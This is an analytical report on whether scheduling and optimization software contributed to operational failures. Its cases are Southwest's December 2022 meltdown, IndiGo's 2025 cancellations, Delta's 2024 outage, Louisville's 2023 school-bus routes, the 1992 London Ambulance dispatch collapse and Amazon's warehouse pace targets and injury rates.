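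Watterson says the weather problem became a crew-scheduling problem on Saturday 24 December. The storm had moved east and was disrupting more airports, and the airline was cancelling flights closer and closer to departure. Over the weekend, the crew schedulers told flight dispatchers that they could take no more inquiries. Pilots who phoned for instructions spent hours on hold, and Murray testified that the union had screenshots of a 17-hour wait (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The office that booked hotels for crews also fell behind. Crews without a room couldn't rest, which put more flights at risk. Murray estimates that over 1,000 pilots had duty days longer than 15 hours during the crisis.

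On Monday 26 December, Southwest decided to cancel about two-thirds of its flights for each of the next three days. Southwest's final summary puts the reduced schedule at about 1,500 departures a day, compared with a holiday peak of about 4,000. Senator Tammy Duckworth, in written questions to the company, put Southwest's cancellations from 27 to 29 December at 7,566, compared with 1,077 for all other airlines combined. Southwest flew a full schedule again on Friday 30 December, with few problems.

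### How the crew records went stale

Denver and Midway are two of Southwest's eleven crew bases, and a quarter of its flight crews start and finish work there. A crew usually works a three-day sequence of flights across the network, called a pairing. If a Denver crew's pairing contains nine flights and Southwest cancels the first because of snow, the other eight have no crew, even those between cities with clear skies, unless the crew can catch up with its plane. A cancellation in the middle of a pairing has a similar effect and also leaves the crew in the wrong city.

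Schedulers can repair a broken pairing by calling in a reserve crew, reassigning a crew from another flight, or flying the original crew as passengers to a place where it can rejoin its schedule. Southwest's schedulers used a GE Aerospace optimizer that employees called SkySolver. It proposed new assignments based only on existing crew schedules, which people had to keep up to date.

During a disruption, the legal pairings a solver can choose depend on where each crew is and how many hours it can still work. If the records place a crew in Denver when it is in Nashville, the solver can produce a cheap, legal plan that assigns flights from Denver to a crew that isn't there. Watterson testified that the schedulers couldn't record changes quickly enough, and that without current schedules the software couldn't find crews for unstaffed flights.

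Crew scheduling can fall behind events quite suddenly. Suppose that changes to crew schedules arrive at 100 an hour and the schedulers can process 80. The backlog grows by 20 an hour, so after eight hours it holds 160 changes, or two hours' work. Watterson told the Senate Commerce Committee that waves of cancellations came within two hours of departure. Once the backlog exceeds two hours, those flights should already have left by the time a scheduler reaches them. Jordan later said the software had to solve problems that were in the past, and Murray says SkySolver was never designed to do that.

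The backlog also grew because crews who hadn't been reassigned left more flights uncovered, which led to more late cancellations and then more schedule changes. Pilots who didn't know where to go phoned in, while schedulers made calls to locate pilots.

Accurate records alone wouldn't have solved the whole problem. Repairing a few broken pairings is a fairly small task because the solver can keep the rest of the plan, but mass cancellations leave little of the plan to keep. Watterson wrote in his testimony that the main gap in the technology was that the crew software had no function for working through a large backlog of broken pairings.

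A second optimizer made matters worse, according to Murray. Flight dispatchers used an in-house program called Baker to re-plan the routes of aircraft and passengers, but its model contained little information about crews. Baker might find a spare plane for a flight from Phoenix, but if the only pilots there had run out of legal hours, the flight would still fail, probably at the last minute. Planning aircraft and crews separately only adds some cost on a normal day, but in a crisis it can produce plans that nobody can carry out.

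SkySolver also handled pilots and flight attendants separately, so a flight could leave only if the plans for planes, pilots and flight attendants all covered it. If each plan covered 80% of flights and the gaps fell at random, only about 51% of flights would have all three.

The reset worked by preventing late changes. Southwest cancelled flights in batches, ahead of time, and used the quiet days to move planes and crews to where the full schedule would need them. It operated 517 flights with no passengers during the crisis, many of them on routes where it had cancelled passenger flights, so stranded travellers watched empty planes leave for the cities they were trying to reach. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers. One spent five days at work without flying a plane and ended up in Phoenix, 1,000 miles from his base.

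Murray criticises how managers chose which flights to cancel. He says they cut flights that appeared to have no crew, which broke the pairings of crews due to fly the same planes later. He adds that almost all the cancelled flights had an assigned captain and first officer. That evidence is weakened by the out-of-date records behind the assignments, since a pilot listed for a flight wasn't necessarily at the gate. Still, the number of pilots riding as passengers makes a simple shortage of pilots an unlikely explanation.

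### Competing explanations

Watterson told the Senate Commerce Committee that the root cause was Southwest's limited capacity for winter operations, and he called the crew-scheduling system the "last domino". Before the storm, the airline had estimated from past experience how many planes an hour it could de-ice at Denver and Midway. The estimates were too high, so it planned more flights than it could handle.

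Murray told the same hearing that he disagreed about the main cause. Other airlines faced the same storm and recovered sooner, although probably few depended as heavily on both Denver and Midway. Flights resumed at Denver on the 23rd and at Midway on the 24th, but the mass cancellations lasted until the 29th. Weather and equipment therefore explain the start of the disruption much better than its length.

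Neglected software better explains why the collapse lasted so long. Murray describes the crew-scheduling technology and processes as dating from the 1990s, and contrasts the lack of investment with the $430 million in dividends that Southwest announced two weeks before the storm. Watterson replied at the hearing that the airline had paid shareholders only after funding its other needs, including technology. He said Southwest had upgraded the crew system earlier in 2022, but acknowledged that the system's modernization was at an early stage, behind that of the maintenance systems. The dividend shows that Southwest had money to spend, but not that managers had turned down an upgrade that would have prevented the collapse.

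Some senators and journalists blamed Southwest's point-to-point network. An airline with hubs can often cancel a round trip from a hub, and the plane and crew stay there. Southwest's planes and crews move through a chain of cities, so a cancellation in one city can leave the next without a plane or crew. Murray rejected this explanation and said the network worked well when managers ran it properly. Clifford Winston, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told the committee that Southwest's network wasn't very different from those of other airlines. Salvaña and colleagues' simulation of cascades is too abstract to show whether the network was to blame.

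The two sides come closest to agreeing on management as an explanation. Watterson concedes that communication broke down between the airline's control centre, its local stations and its crew schedulers. Southwest Airlines lists three root causes: poor collaboration between teams, winter operations, and waves of late cancellations that forced staff to work by hand. It also found that it had needed objective criteria for when to escalate its response. Watterson says the crew problem had become the main one by 24 December, but managers didn't order the reset until the 26th. An earlier reset would have required no new software and would probably have shortened the crisis.

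These explanations fit together reasonably well. Snow and scarce equipment disrupted many crew pairings, the network spread the disruption to other cities, the software couldn't repair the pairings at that scale, and managers took too long to reduce the load. The evidence isn't sufficient to estimate reliably how many cancellations each of the four caused.

### A reconstruction from flight records

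Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare Event Modeling with Self-Regularized Normalizing Flows*, used public records of departures and arrivals to infer where Southwest's aircraft were at the start of each day, which airlines don't publish. They built a simulation of Southwest's network and looked for the hidden conditions, such as the number of planes at each airport, that would best account for the recorded delays and cancellations.

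A crisis provides very few days of data, and a flexible statistical model can easily fit the quirks of those days instead of a general pattern. The researchers' method trains one model on normal days and on several random samples of the crisis days, and penalizes it when the samples lead to very different answers. The researchers applied the method to the first four days of the disruption, before the reset, at Southwest's ten busiest airports.

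Dawson and colleagues found that planes took longer to get through Denver, Midway and Dallas, which had severe cold, but not through Las Vegas. Aircraft were distributed about as usual on the first day, but over the next three days Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix developed growing deficits of aircraft. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half the aircraft bound for them pass through Denver or Midway. The researchers suggest that this is how local delays became a national problem, and that deficits at such airports could serve as an early warning.

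The result supports the idea that Southwest's routes spread the disruption. It doesn't show that a hub network would have done better, because the researchers didn't simulate one. Their sample was also small, at 405 to 497 flights a day, or roughly a tenth of the airline's peak schedule. It ended on 24 December, just as the crew problem was becoming the main one.

The most important limit is that the simulation has no crews. It gives each flight a probability of cancellation of

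$$1 - (1 - p_c)\,\sigma\!\left(10 \times \frac{\text{available aircraft}}{\text{departing flights}}\right)$$

where $p_c$ is the airport's ordinary cancellation rate and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If $p_c$ is 5%, a flight has a 5% chance of cancellation when there is a plane for every departure, and about a 31% chance when there is one plane for every ten. With no planes at all, the formula gives 52.5%, although the paper describes the probability as approaching 1. Flights that escape cancellation wait until a plane is free.

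The simulation can't directly represent a plane parked in Las Vegas without pilots, so the method attributes the missing departure to something else, such as fewer planes or a higher ordinary cancellation rate. Some of the inferred aircraft deficit may therefore be a crew deficit. In a message to staff on 26 December, which Murray quotes, Watterson said that Southwest had aircraft available but that its technology couldn't match crews to them. His account is compatible with the inferred aircraft deficit, since a plane stuck in Denver without a crew is also missing from Las Vegas. But the reconstruction can't show which shortage came first.

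### Whether an optimizer did the harm

Watterson testified that the crew software "didn't stop working", but he also told the Senate Commerce Committee that it "fell down, so to speak". A solver can run normally and still be useless if its inputs are wrong, so the software may have been brittle even if it never crashed. Watterson distinguished SkySolver, which he called a decision support tool, from the underlying scheduling system, which he said had functioned well.

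Murray says that other airlines used the same GE product during the storm without trouble, though he gives no source. If he is right, the product alone wasn't enough to cause a collapse. But the other airlines may have had the same weakness and too few broken pairings for it to matter. In its final summary, Southwest says that the vendor's new function for handling a backlog was meant to help other airlines as well, which suggests that they had lacked it too.

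Watterson said in a message of 26 December that, in the company's "desired state", a solver would match crews with aircraft quickly and accurately. He did not say that better software would have prevented the crisis, though people have taken the message as an admission of that. A better solver might well have shortened the second half of the disruption, but it would still have needed data on where the crews were, and it couldn't have de-iced planes.

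This case gives only limited support to the theory that optimization strips out slack. Watterson testified that Southwest had more employees per aircraft than ever before, and Murray agrees that there were enough pilots. The airline lacked spare capacity to process changes, including schedulers, phone lines and software that could handle a backlog. A crew-cost formula would not normally include these. Neither man said in his written testimony how much spare time the original pairings contained, so it remains possible that a looser schedule would have held up better.

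Baker comes closest to having done harm by optimizing. If Murray's account is right, Baker produced plans that scored well for aircraft and passengers but failed because its model left out most of what mattered about crews. But his is the only detailed account of Baker's role, and he doesn't estimate how many flights the airline lost because of it. SkySolver contributed mainly by failing to help when the airline needed it.

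On balance, the harm came more from lacking a good enough recovery optimizer than from having an optimizer. But although Southwest could build a schedule of 4,000 flights a day, it had come to depend on software for repairs that its staff could no longer make by hand at that scale. Schedulers could still overrule the software, and they did set it aside to match crews to planes with pencil and paper, but this was far too slow.

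### Costs, penalty and repairs

Murray gives 16,700 cancelled flights, while Louisville Public Media (2023) reported 16,900. The Department of Transportation uses 16,900 for flights that Southwest either cancelled or significantly delayed between 21 December and 2 January, so the higher count may include some flights that eventually left.

Southwest paid passengers more than $600 million in refunds and reimbursements. Murray cites an estimated total cost of $820 million. According to Transport Topics' *Southwest Reaches $140 Million Settlement for 2022 Meltdown*, the company put the cost at more than $1.1 billion, including several months of lost ticket sales. The airline also had to return nearly 100,000 bags.

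Witnesses and senators described losses that a refund doesn't cover. One woman who needed her epilepsy medicine drove ten hours from Charleston to Nashville because Southwest had no flights for days. Another missed her own wedding, although her flight was due to arrive more than two days before it. A passenger with stage-four cancer was stranded in Chicago on the way home for treatment.

In December 2023 the Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million for how it treated customers during and after the disruption. Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown* reported that the fine was 30 times larger than any earlier consumer protection fine the department had issued. The department found that the airline had failed to provide adequate telephone help to hundreds of thousands of people, prompt notice of changes to over a million, and proper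 refunds to thousands. Southwest denied breaking any law.

Some of the refund failures involved much simpler software than SkySolver. Southwest's refund website treated a request as invalid if the passenger made any typing error, such as entering a zero for the letter O in a booking code. The site displayed no error message and collected no contact details, so thousands of people wrongly thought they had applied. Southwest refunded them only after the department's auditors found the problem.

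As part of the settlement, the department closed its investigation into unrealistic scheduling without deciding whether Southwest had broken the rules. It also made no judgment on the scheduling software, so the penalty is poor evidence about whether an optimizer was at fault.

Southwest owed only $35 million in cash out of the $140 million. The department credited it with $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given to passengers, and with $72 million in return for $90 million in future vouchers for passengers it seriously delayed.

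Southwest repaired its crew software quickly. Watterson told senators on 9 February that a fix for SkySolver would go live the next day, six weeks after the airline had returned to a full schedule. Southwest also trained extra staff to help the crew schedulers in an emergency and set clearer rules for escalating problems. The equipment took longer, and in July 2023 the company was still working through a list that included more de-icing trucks and pads, 200 engine covers and heaters for ground vehicles. The remaining work was due by the following winter.

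The Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025), issued that December, waived the last $11 million of the cash penalty and instead gave Southwest credit for spending $112.4 million on its operations control centre, including new optimizers for aircraft and crew recovery. The department noted that Southwest had risen from sixth to third among the ten largest US airlines for punctuality, and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed, and attributed the improvement largely to this investment. But Watterson had testified that Southwest already ranked third for punctuality in January 2023, before the SkySolver fix went live. A good ranking in ordinary months is also weak evidence that the new optimizers would cope with another storm like Elliott.

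## Official inquiries into other failed schedules and dispatch systems

American regulators closed their Southwest case without ruling on the airline's schedule or its software. Investigators of some other failures went further. India's aviation regulator blamed "over-optimisation" for mass cancellations at IndiGo in 2025. Auditors in Louisville, Kentucky, examined the settings behind a failed set of school-bus routes, and an official panel in London worked out why an ambulance dispatch system broke down in 1992. Delta's slow recovery from a computer outage in 2024 is much weaker evidence about planning software than these cases are.

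### IndiGo, December 2025

In 2025 India introduced stricter limits on pilots' duty hours in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, the aviation minister, Naidu (2025), says IndiGo assured the government that it would comply fully and could fly its winter schedule. The regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, says it repeatedly told the airline to prepare. Onmanorama's *DGCA panel submits probe report on IndiGo flight disruptions* (2025) reports that, in the regulator's view, IndiGo failed to forecast how many crews it would have, train people in time, or realign its rosters.

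Delays and cancellations began to spread in late November. From 3 to 5 December IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, which stranded more than 300,000 passengers. It flew only 706 flights on 5 December.

A four-member committee investigated IndiGo's flight disruptions for the regulator, which announced the findings in January. *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the main causes found as over-optimisation of operations, poor preparation for the new rules, deficient software support, and weaknesses in management. IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise duty periods. It also relied increasingly on flying crews as passengers to their next job and on swapping aircraft between flights, and left very little margin for recovery.

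A new rest rule easily disrupts such rosters. Suppose 100 crews may each work up to 60 hours a fortnight, and the timetable needs 5,900 hours of crew time. If the limit drops to 55 hours, the crews can supply only 5,500, and about 7% of the timetable has no crew. An airline that needed only 5,200 hours from the same crews could absorb the change. If rosters already give crews only the legal minimum rest, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts, raising that minimum protects crews but also makes many rosters illegal at once.

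"Over-optimisation" seems to describe a management policy more than a software fault. A solver that finds the cheapest legal roster has done what its users asked, and people have to decide how much reserve the roster should contain. The regulator listed software deficiencies as a separate cause. It also criticised an "overriding focus on maximising utilisation" of crew, aircraft and network, according to Deccan Herald, which is a business objective. It sanctioned managers, cautioning the chief executive, warning the chief operating officer, and ordering IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from his duties.

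The published accounts of the findings don't name a program or explain what was wrong with the software. An airline of IndiGo's size almost certainly builds its rosters with an optimizer, so the case is stronger support than Southwest's collapse for the theory that optimizing for cost removes slack. But it isn't evidence that a program did anything its users hadn't intended.

IndiGo's own explanation gives little detail. Its board said on 17 January that it would act on the regulator's orders and that a review of the airline's internal processes had been under way since December. According to The Wire, a parliamentary panel found both the airline's and the regulator's replies "evasive". A junior minister later told parliament that the causes included over-optimisation of flight schedules (Angel One, *DGCA Tightens Monitoring of Airlines After IndiGo Disruptions in December 2025*), but this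 mostly repeated the committee's list.

The regulator fined IndiGo 222 million rupees. An aviation consultant quoted by Outlook Business put the fine at roughly $2.2 million and considered it far too light. By comparison, IndiGo had refunded passengers more than 7.5 billion rupees by the time Naidu spoke. Besides the fine, the airline must provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which it gets back in stages as the regulator certifies its reforms.

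IndiGo recovered quickly and was operating over 1,800 flights a day again when Naidu addressed parliament that December. The government told it to add reserve crew, and the regulator cut its winter schedule by 10%, according to The Week's *IndiGo flight disruptions Panel submits probe report to DGCA* (2025). But most of the fine was a daily penalty for breaking the new duty rules from 5 December to 10 February. IndiGo therefore restored its flights well before its rosters complied, and some of the recovery may have depended on giving pilots less rest.

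### Delta, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines took much longer to recover than its competitors. KQED (2024) reported that on the fourth day Delta still accounted for more than half of US flight cancellations, and that its chief information officer said staff were trying to fix a vital crew-scheduling program.

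Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said in a statement quoted by CIO Dive that a crew-tracking tool couldn't "effectively process the unprecedented number of changes" that followed the shutdown. Delta then didn't know where its crews were. Fortune (2024) reported at second hand that the system didn't recognise some pilots who were in position and ready to fly. According to FLYING's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million*, the tracking problem lasted nearly a week and Delta cancelled about 30% of its flights.

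Delta's outage doesn't belong in a list of harms from optimizers, though it resembles Southwest's problem with out-of-date crew records and shows how much an airline depends on knowing where its crews are. A fault from outside the airline disabled Delta's tool, which tracked crews, and nothing in these accounts shows that software for planning their work made things worse. These accounts also rely mainly on Delta, which was preparing to seek compensation from CrowdStrike and Microsoft.

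### Louisville's school buses, August 2023

Jefferson County Public Schools, the Louisville school district, had too few bus drivers. It ended the 2022–23 school year with 731 routes, and its staff expected to have about 550 drivers for the next one. A new school-choice plan would also need at least 100 more routes. The district hired the company AlphaRoute to find start times and bus routes that needed fewer drivers, since one bus can serve several schools in a morning if they start at different times. In July 2023 AlphaRoute delivered a plan that used 567 buses.

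Some children got home at nearly 10 p.m. on 9 August, the first day of school, according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*. The district then cancelled several days of classes. It commissioned an audit from the consultancy Prismatic Services, which published its findings in March 2024.

Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* reports that 68% of the morning arrivals in the district's bus location data came after the bell. The share was 45% for schools that started at 7:40, 74% for those that started at 8:40, and 82% for those that started at 9:40. This pattern is consistent with buses carrying delays from one run to the next. The true figures may be somewhat lower because the district had set up the tracking boundaries around its schools badly.

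The audit is especially useful because it records what went into the model. The district told AlphaRoute that its main objective was greater efficiency in order to improve students' experience, for instance through shorter rides and less crowded buses. AlphaRoute's notes recorded the objective as reducing the number of buses and moving certain schools' start times. AlphaRoute also changed several of the district's numbers:

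| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's later note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | 15–20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

For a run with 15 stops and 45 students, the district's numbers allow 22.5 minutes for stopping and boarding, while AlphaRoute's allow just over 11. If the district was right and the final routes used AlphaRoute's numbers, a bus with no other spare time would be about 34 minutes behind after three such runs, even in perfect traffic. But the district's numbers were partly guesses, since its representative had put question marks after several of them. AlphaRoute also lowered the number of older students per bus, which made it harder to cut the number of buses.

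AlphaRoute blamed the failure on about 5,000 stops that district staff had added by hand without adjusting the buses' travel times. Prismatic replied that staff needed many of those stops to repair the plan. By its account, AlphaRoute had left out most students at two schools and about 1,500 others who had permission to stay at their old schools after a boundary change. Prismatic's estimates for the various repairs add up to 5,018 stops, close to the 5,026 that staff added. But Prismatic reached 3,000 of these by assuming that each of the 1,500 students needed a separate new stop in the morning and another in the afternoon. Neither the company nor the district could say how many stops staff had added for each reason.

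AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that the company had built complete routes for every school and that fewer than 100 students lacked a stop. This disagreement is too large to explain by different ways of counting, and the published evidence doesn't settle it.

The added stops probably caused some of the delay. Spread evenly, 2,500 extra morning stops are four to five per bus. At two minutes each, they would make a bus about nine minutes late by the end of the morning. A plan to deliver children 15 minutes before the bell could have absorbed this delay, but a plan to deliver them 5 minutes before couldn't. AlphaRoute may therefore be right about what disrupted its plan, and Prismatic may also be right that the plan was too fragile.

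The two sides also disagree about why the routes arrived only weeks before school started. Hanlon says AlphaRoute delivered a package in May that it meant to be final, and that the district then asked for another with new data. Emails show that the district sent data for a "final scenario" on 13 June. Prismatic's founder, Tatia Prieto, responds in Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024) that the May files were incomplete and that AlphaRoute had shared them so staff could check the stop locations.

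Prismatic blamed the district at least as much as the contractor. Managers had largely excluded the transportation department from the planning, and its coordinators didn't see the finished routes until July. Several days before school opened, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late, but they went ahead anyway. The superintendent, Marty Pollio, accepted most of the audit's findings but called some of its conclusions inaccurate, WHAS11 reported.

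People had time to reject this recommended plan, and they were still slow to fix it. In a survey that ran from December 2023 to early January, more than half of the principals at schools with later finishing times said their last bus arrived over an hour after dismissal. For the next school year, the district stopped providing buses to magnet schools, specialised schools that take students from a wide area. A driver later told WDRB that things had become far better and that drivers had more or less designed their own routes. But the district had fewer children to carry by then, so the improvement isn't a fair test of whether drivers plan routes better than software.

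Of these cases, Louisville provides the most direct evidence that an optimized plan lacked slack. The fault lay mainly in the objective and time allowances that people had chosen. A better solver with the same settings might have found a plan with even fewer buses and less room for delay.

### The London Ambulance Service, 1992

The London Ambulance Service covered 6.8 million residents and took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Under its paper system, staff wrote the details of each call on a form, a conveyor belt carried the form across the control room, and an allocator chose an ambulance. The new software was supposed to track vehicles automatically, propose the best one for each call, and send instructions to a screen in the ambulance.

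At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched fully to its new dispatch system. It removed the paper backup, stopped dividing London into three areas, and told staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) concluded that this could work only with almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free.

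The information was imperfect because radio messages failed in some places, and crews sometimes pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. The software then sent several ambulances to one call, or sent a distant one when a closer one was free. Its error messages piled up and slowed it down. Frustrated crews may have become less reliable about reporting their status. Patients who had waited too long rang again, so staff took longer to answer new calls, and the average time to answer a call peaked at around 10 minutes on the first day.

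The panel found that the computer system hadn't failed in a technical sense on 26 and 27 October. It had done what its designers intended, but the design had "fatal flaws". Thirty years later, Southwest's solver was also running normally, but its crew records were out of date.

The health secretary, Virginia Bottomley, at first blamed an excessive number of calls. The panel showed that on both days the service carried fewer emergency patients than the October average, and that repeat calls accounted for most of the apparent surge. Bottomley told the House of Commons that her earlier statement was "not strictly accurate" (Hansard, 1993).

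The London case is also the closest to a comparison of software with and without human correction. For months before the collapse, staff had used the same program alongside paper printouts, correcting vehicle records and overriding poor proposals. The panel found no relevant change to the software in the weeks before the collapse. On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to this mixed method, which worked reasonably well for a week. This suggests that taking away people's ability to correct the program did more damage than any new fault in it. The comparison is imperfect because the service also rearranged the control room on 26 October, had too few call takers during the collapse, and added more afterwards.

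The system then crashed on 4 November, shortly after 2 a.m. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time the system sent out an ambulance, and after three weeks no memory remained. The backup computer didn't take over, and staff returned to pen and paper. This ordinary bug had nothing to do with how the software chose ambulances. The crash caused little disruption because the night was quiet.

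The official inquiry panel reported that coroners had considered 26 cases since November 1991 and hadn't blamed the ambulance service for a death in any of them. Many accounts still say that the collapse killed people. Press reports at the time mentioned 20 deaths, and a trade union said that the untested computer had led directly to patients dying. *Safety failure*, an academic account, repeats the figure of about 20 and cites the official inquiry in the next paragraph. The Independent reported that the service had given evidence at more than 20 coroners' courts since the breakdown, but a service can give evidence about a death without being found responsible for it.

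The figure of 20 deaths therefore has no good support. The delays may still have caused some deaths. A coroner looks at one death at a time and can rarely tell whether a faster ambulance would have saved that person, so delays to many calls could raise the death rate without any single death being traceable to them. Comparing patients' survival on those two days with survival on ordinary days would be a better test, though two days might well be too few to detect an effect. The panel did establish that patients waited much longer and suffered extra distress.

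The panel put most of the blame on management, which had imposed an impossible timetable and bought the system from a small company that had never built one like it. Staff had incomplete training, and nobody had fully tested the software. The service's chief executive and chairman resigned. By February 1993 staff were answering emergency calls within six seconds on average. The panel still wanted London to have computerised dispatch, but wanted it introduced in stages over about four years, with human allocators at first treating its automatic proposals only as suggestions.

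### How far case reports can be trusted

Authorities rarely investigate an operation unless it collapses. Suppose 100 airlines run tight rosters and two of them collapse within a decade. Inquiries would find a tight roster behind both collapses, although the other 98 ran tight rosters without collapsing. The IndiGo case allows a partial check, because Naidu told parliament that all other Indian airlines, which faced the same change in the law, were operating smoothly. Some of them presumably use optimizers too, so using one wasn't enough to cause a collapse.

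Investigators can have interests of their own. India's regulator was investigating events that it had failed to prevent, and the aviation ministry ordered a separate inquiry into the regulator itself. AlphaRoute called Prismatic, which advises school districts on bus routes, a competitor with a motive to misrepresent AlphaRoute's work. Prieto replied that her company sells neither algorithms nor routing software. But after she presented the audit, several school board members expressed interest in hiring Prismatic to help with the next year's routes.

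Inquiries can also struggle to get reliable evidence from witnesses. Some of Louisville's staff feared retaliation for talking to the auditors. Few had kept notes of meetings, so the auditors often had to rely on the memories of people who might be blamed for the decisions they described.

Inquiries also tend to list causes without estimating how much each one mattered. The London panel reached 26 main conclusions about the dispatch system, and India's regulator named four primary causes. Readers can find support in either list for blaming the software or the managers. Estimating how much the software contributed would require some idea of what would have happened without it.

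The Louisville audit compares the district with Anne Arundel County, Maryland, which serves a similar number of eligible students with 519 buses and only three start times. But Prismatic, the auditor, had helped that county with its routes, so it had a stake in the plan it compared with AlphaRoute's. Louisville's own earlier routes are a more informative comparison. The district's buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, although AlphaRoute had expected its routes to reduce mileage. The older routes weren't punctual either. In Prismatic's survey, 77% of principals said some buses had typically been missing at dismissal the year before, compared with 95% under the new plan.

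Manual dispatch in London also had dangers. The paper system was slow, and response times were already well below national standards when the service decided to replace it. On New Year's Day 2017, a computer outage forced the service to dispatch ambulances by hand. London Ambulance Service's *New Years Day CAD outage report* (2017) found that one patient who died may have been treated late because of the number of calls and the manual system. The 1993 panel linked no individual death to the computer. But staff in 2017 rarely dispatched by hand and were working on a very busy night, so the outage doesn't show how well a practised manual service would have performed.

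## Injury records and internal studies from warehouses

Warehouse workers are injured even when everything runs on time, without the visible breakdowns of the airline, school-bus and ambulance cases. The evidence therefore consists mainly of injury statistics and companies' internal studies. The injury rate in US warehouses is twice the private-sector average, according to the American workers' advocacy group NELP (2024). Most of the detailed evidence concerns Amazon, which had more than 740,000 workers in over 1,000 US warehouses in 2023.

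The fullest account is *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), from the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee. Majority staff wrote it for the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders. They interviewed 135 workers over 18 months and obtained 285 documents from Amazon, but no emails. Sanders had already called the warehouses "uniquely dangerous" in the letter that opened the investigation, reproduced in the committee's *Appendix C*, so the staff's conclusions deserve more caution than the internal documents they quote. The workers chose to come forward, so their interviews are better evidence of how Amazon manages pace than of how often people get hurt.

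### How Amazon sets the pace

In some warehouses, robots carry tall storage containers to a worker, who puts items in ("stowing") or takes them out ("picking"). Software assigns the tasks and sends the next container, often immediately after the last. It can also direct how high people reach, which can cause or reduce strain. Amazon says its algorithms direct people to pick and stow between mid-thigh and shoulder height, and that this reduced the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%.

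Amazon measures workers' pace by their "rate", the number of items they handle per hour, and by "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans. It also tracks "unknown idle time", when a worker is inactive or logged off without a reason that Amazon accepts. Workers told the committee's staff of expected rates of up to 350 items an hour for stowing and 450 for picking. The expected rate on one packing machine was 600, or a package every six seconds. One man had to average 13 seconds between scans, including any time he spent stretching, using the toilet or waiting for a machine to work again.

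Amazon denies having fixed quotas and says it bases its expectations on what the team at each site is achieving that week, adjusted for the season. The committee's staff call this a word game, because workers and internal documents both refer to expected rates. The two descriptions are compatible, since a target can change every week. It is less clear who or what calculates the targets, though someone at Amazon chose any formula that does. Managers at more than 60 sites use a spreadsheet that takes many of its daily goals from internal company websites, which the staff couldn't open.

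The consequences of missing the target are better documented. Each week, Amazon compares workers who have worked at least 160 hours with others who do the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% may receive a write-up, and repeated write-ups can end in dismissal, although Amazon says this is rare. A group of 200 always has ten people in its slowest 5%, however fast it works, so if those ten speed up enough, ten others replace them. In 2020, Amazon exempted anyone who reached half the expected rate, so a fast group could have nobody to discipline. The staff couldn't establish whether Amazon has kept that exemption.

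Workers can face separate discipline for idle time. One worker said that 48 minutes of idle time came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34.

Software flags slow workers, but people do much of the work of enforcing rates. At several sites, supervisors have to question the slowest workers about their rates every shift. Workstations also offer games in which players advance by working faster. According to an internal auditing program, these games raised productivity by 20%, though Amazon says they are optional and are meant to make the work more engaging.

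Amazon confirmed the 5% rule to the committee in September 2024 and has kept automating since. Amazon's safety report for 2022 put its fleet at more than 750,000 robots, and IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) puts the current fleet at over one million. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, describes two newer systems on Amazon's website. Blue Jay coordinated several robotic arms, but Amazon had stopped using it in its operations by February 2026. Project Eluna is an "agentic" AI model that helps operators make decisions. If operators do make the decisions, Eluna is closer to what Karnofsky called a tool than to an agent.

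### Injury rates and their denominators

American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid, or that leads to missed days, restricted duties or a transfer to another job. The standard rate is

$$\frac{\text{recorded injuries and illnesses} \times 200{,}000}{\text{hours worked}}$$

which gives the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. The committee's staff calculated Amazon's rate from its filings with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator. They took the industry averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

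| Year | Amazon's warehouses | All US warehouses with 1,000 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

The average injury rate for US warehouses of every size was 4.8 in 2023. The staff say Amazon recorded 31% more injuries than the average warehouse, but Amazon's rate of 6.54 is 36% higher than 4.8, so the 31% presumably uses a different base. They also calculate that Amazon's rate was nearly double that of all other warehouses in every year from 2017 to 2023.

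The gap is wider in that second comparison because Amazon is large enough to raise the industry average. If Amazon accounts for 40% of warehouse working hours and its rate is 6.54, then for the overall average to be 4.8, the rate at other companies' warehouses must be about 3.6. Amazon's rate would then be 1.8 times as high as theirs.

Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees. The staff call this misleading because only 168 of the 419 Amazon warehouses in the data are that large. Amazon replies that the buildings in its comparison have 1,400 employees on average. Both figures can be right, since some very large buildings can raise the average. A more serious problem is that the comparison group consists largely of Amazon's own warehouses. Amazon runs 168 of the country's 255 warehouses of this size and employs nearly 80% of the people who work in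 them.

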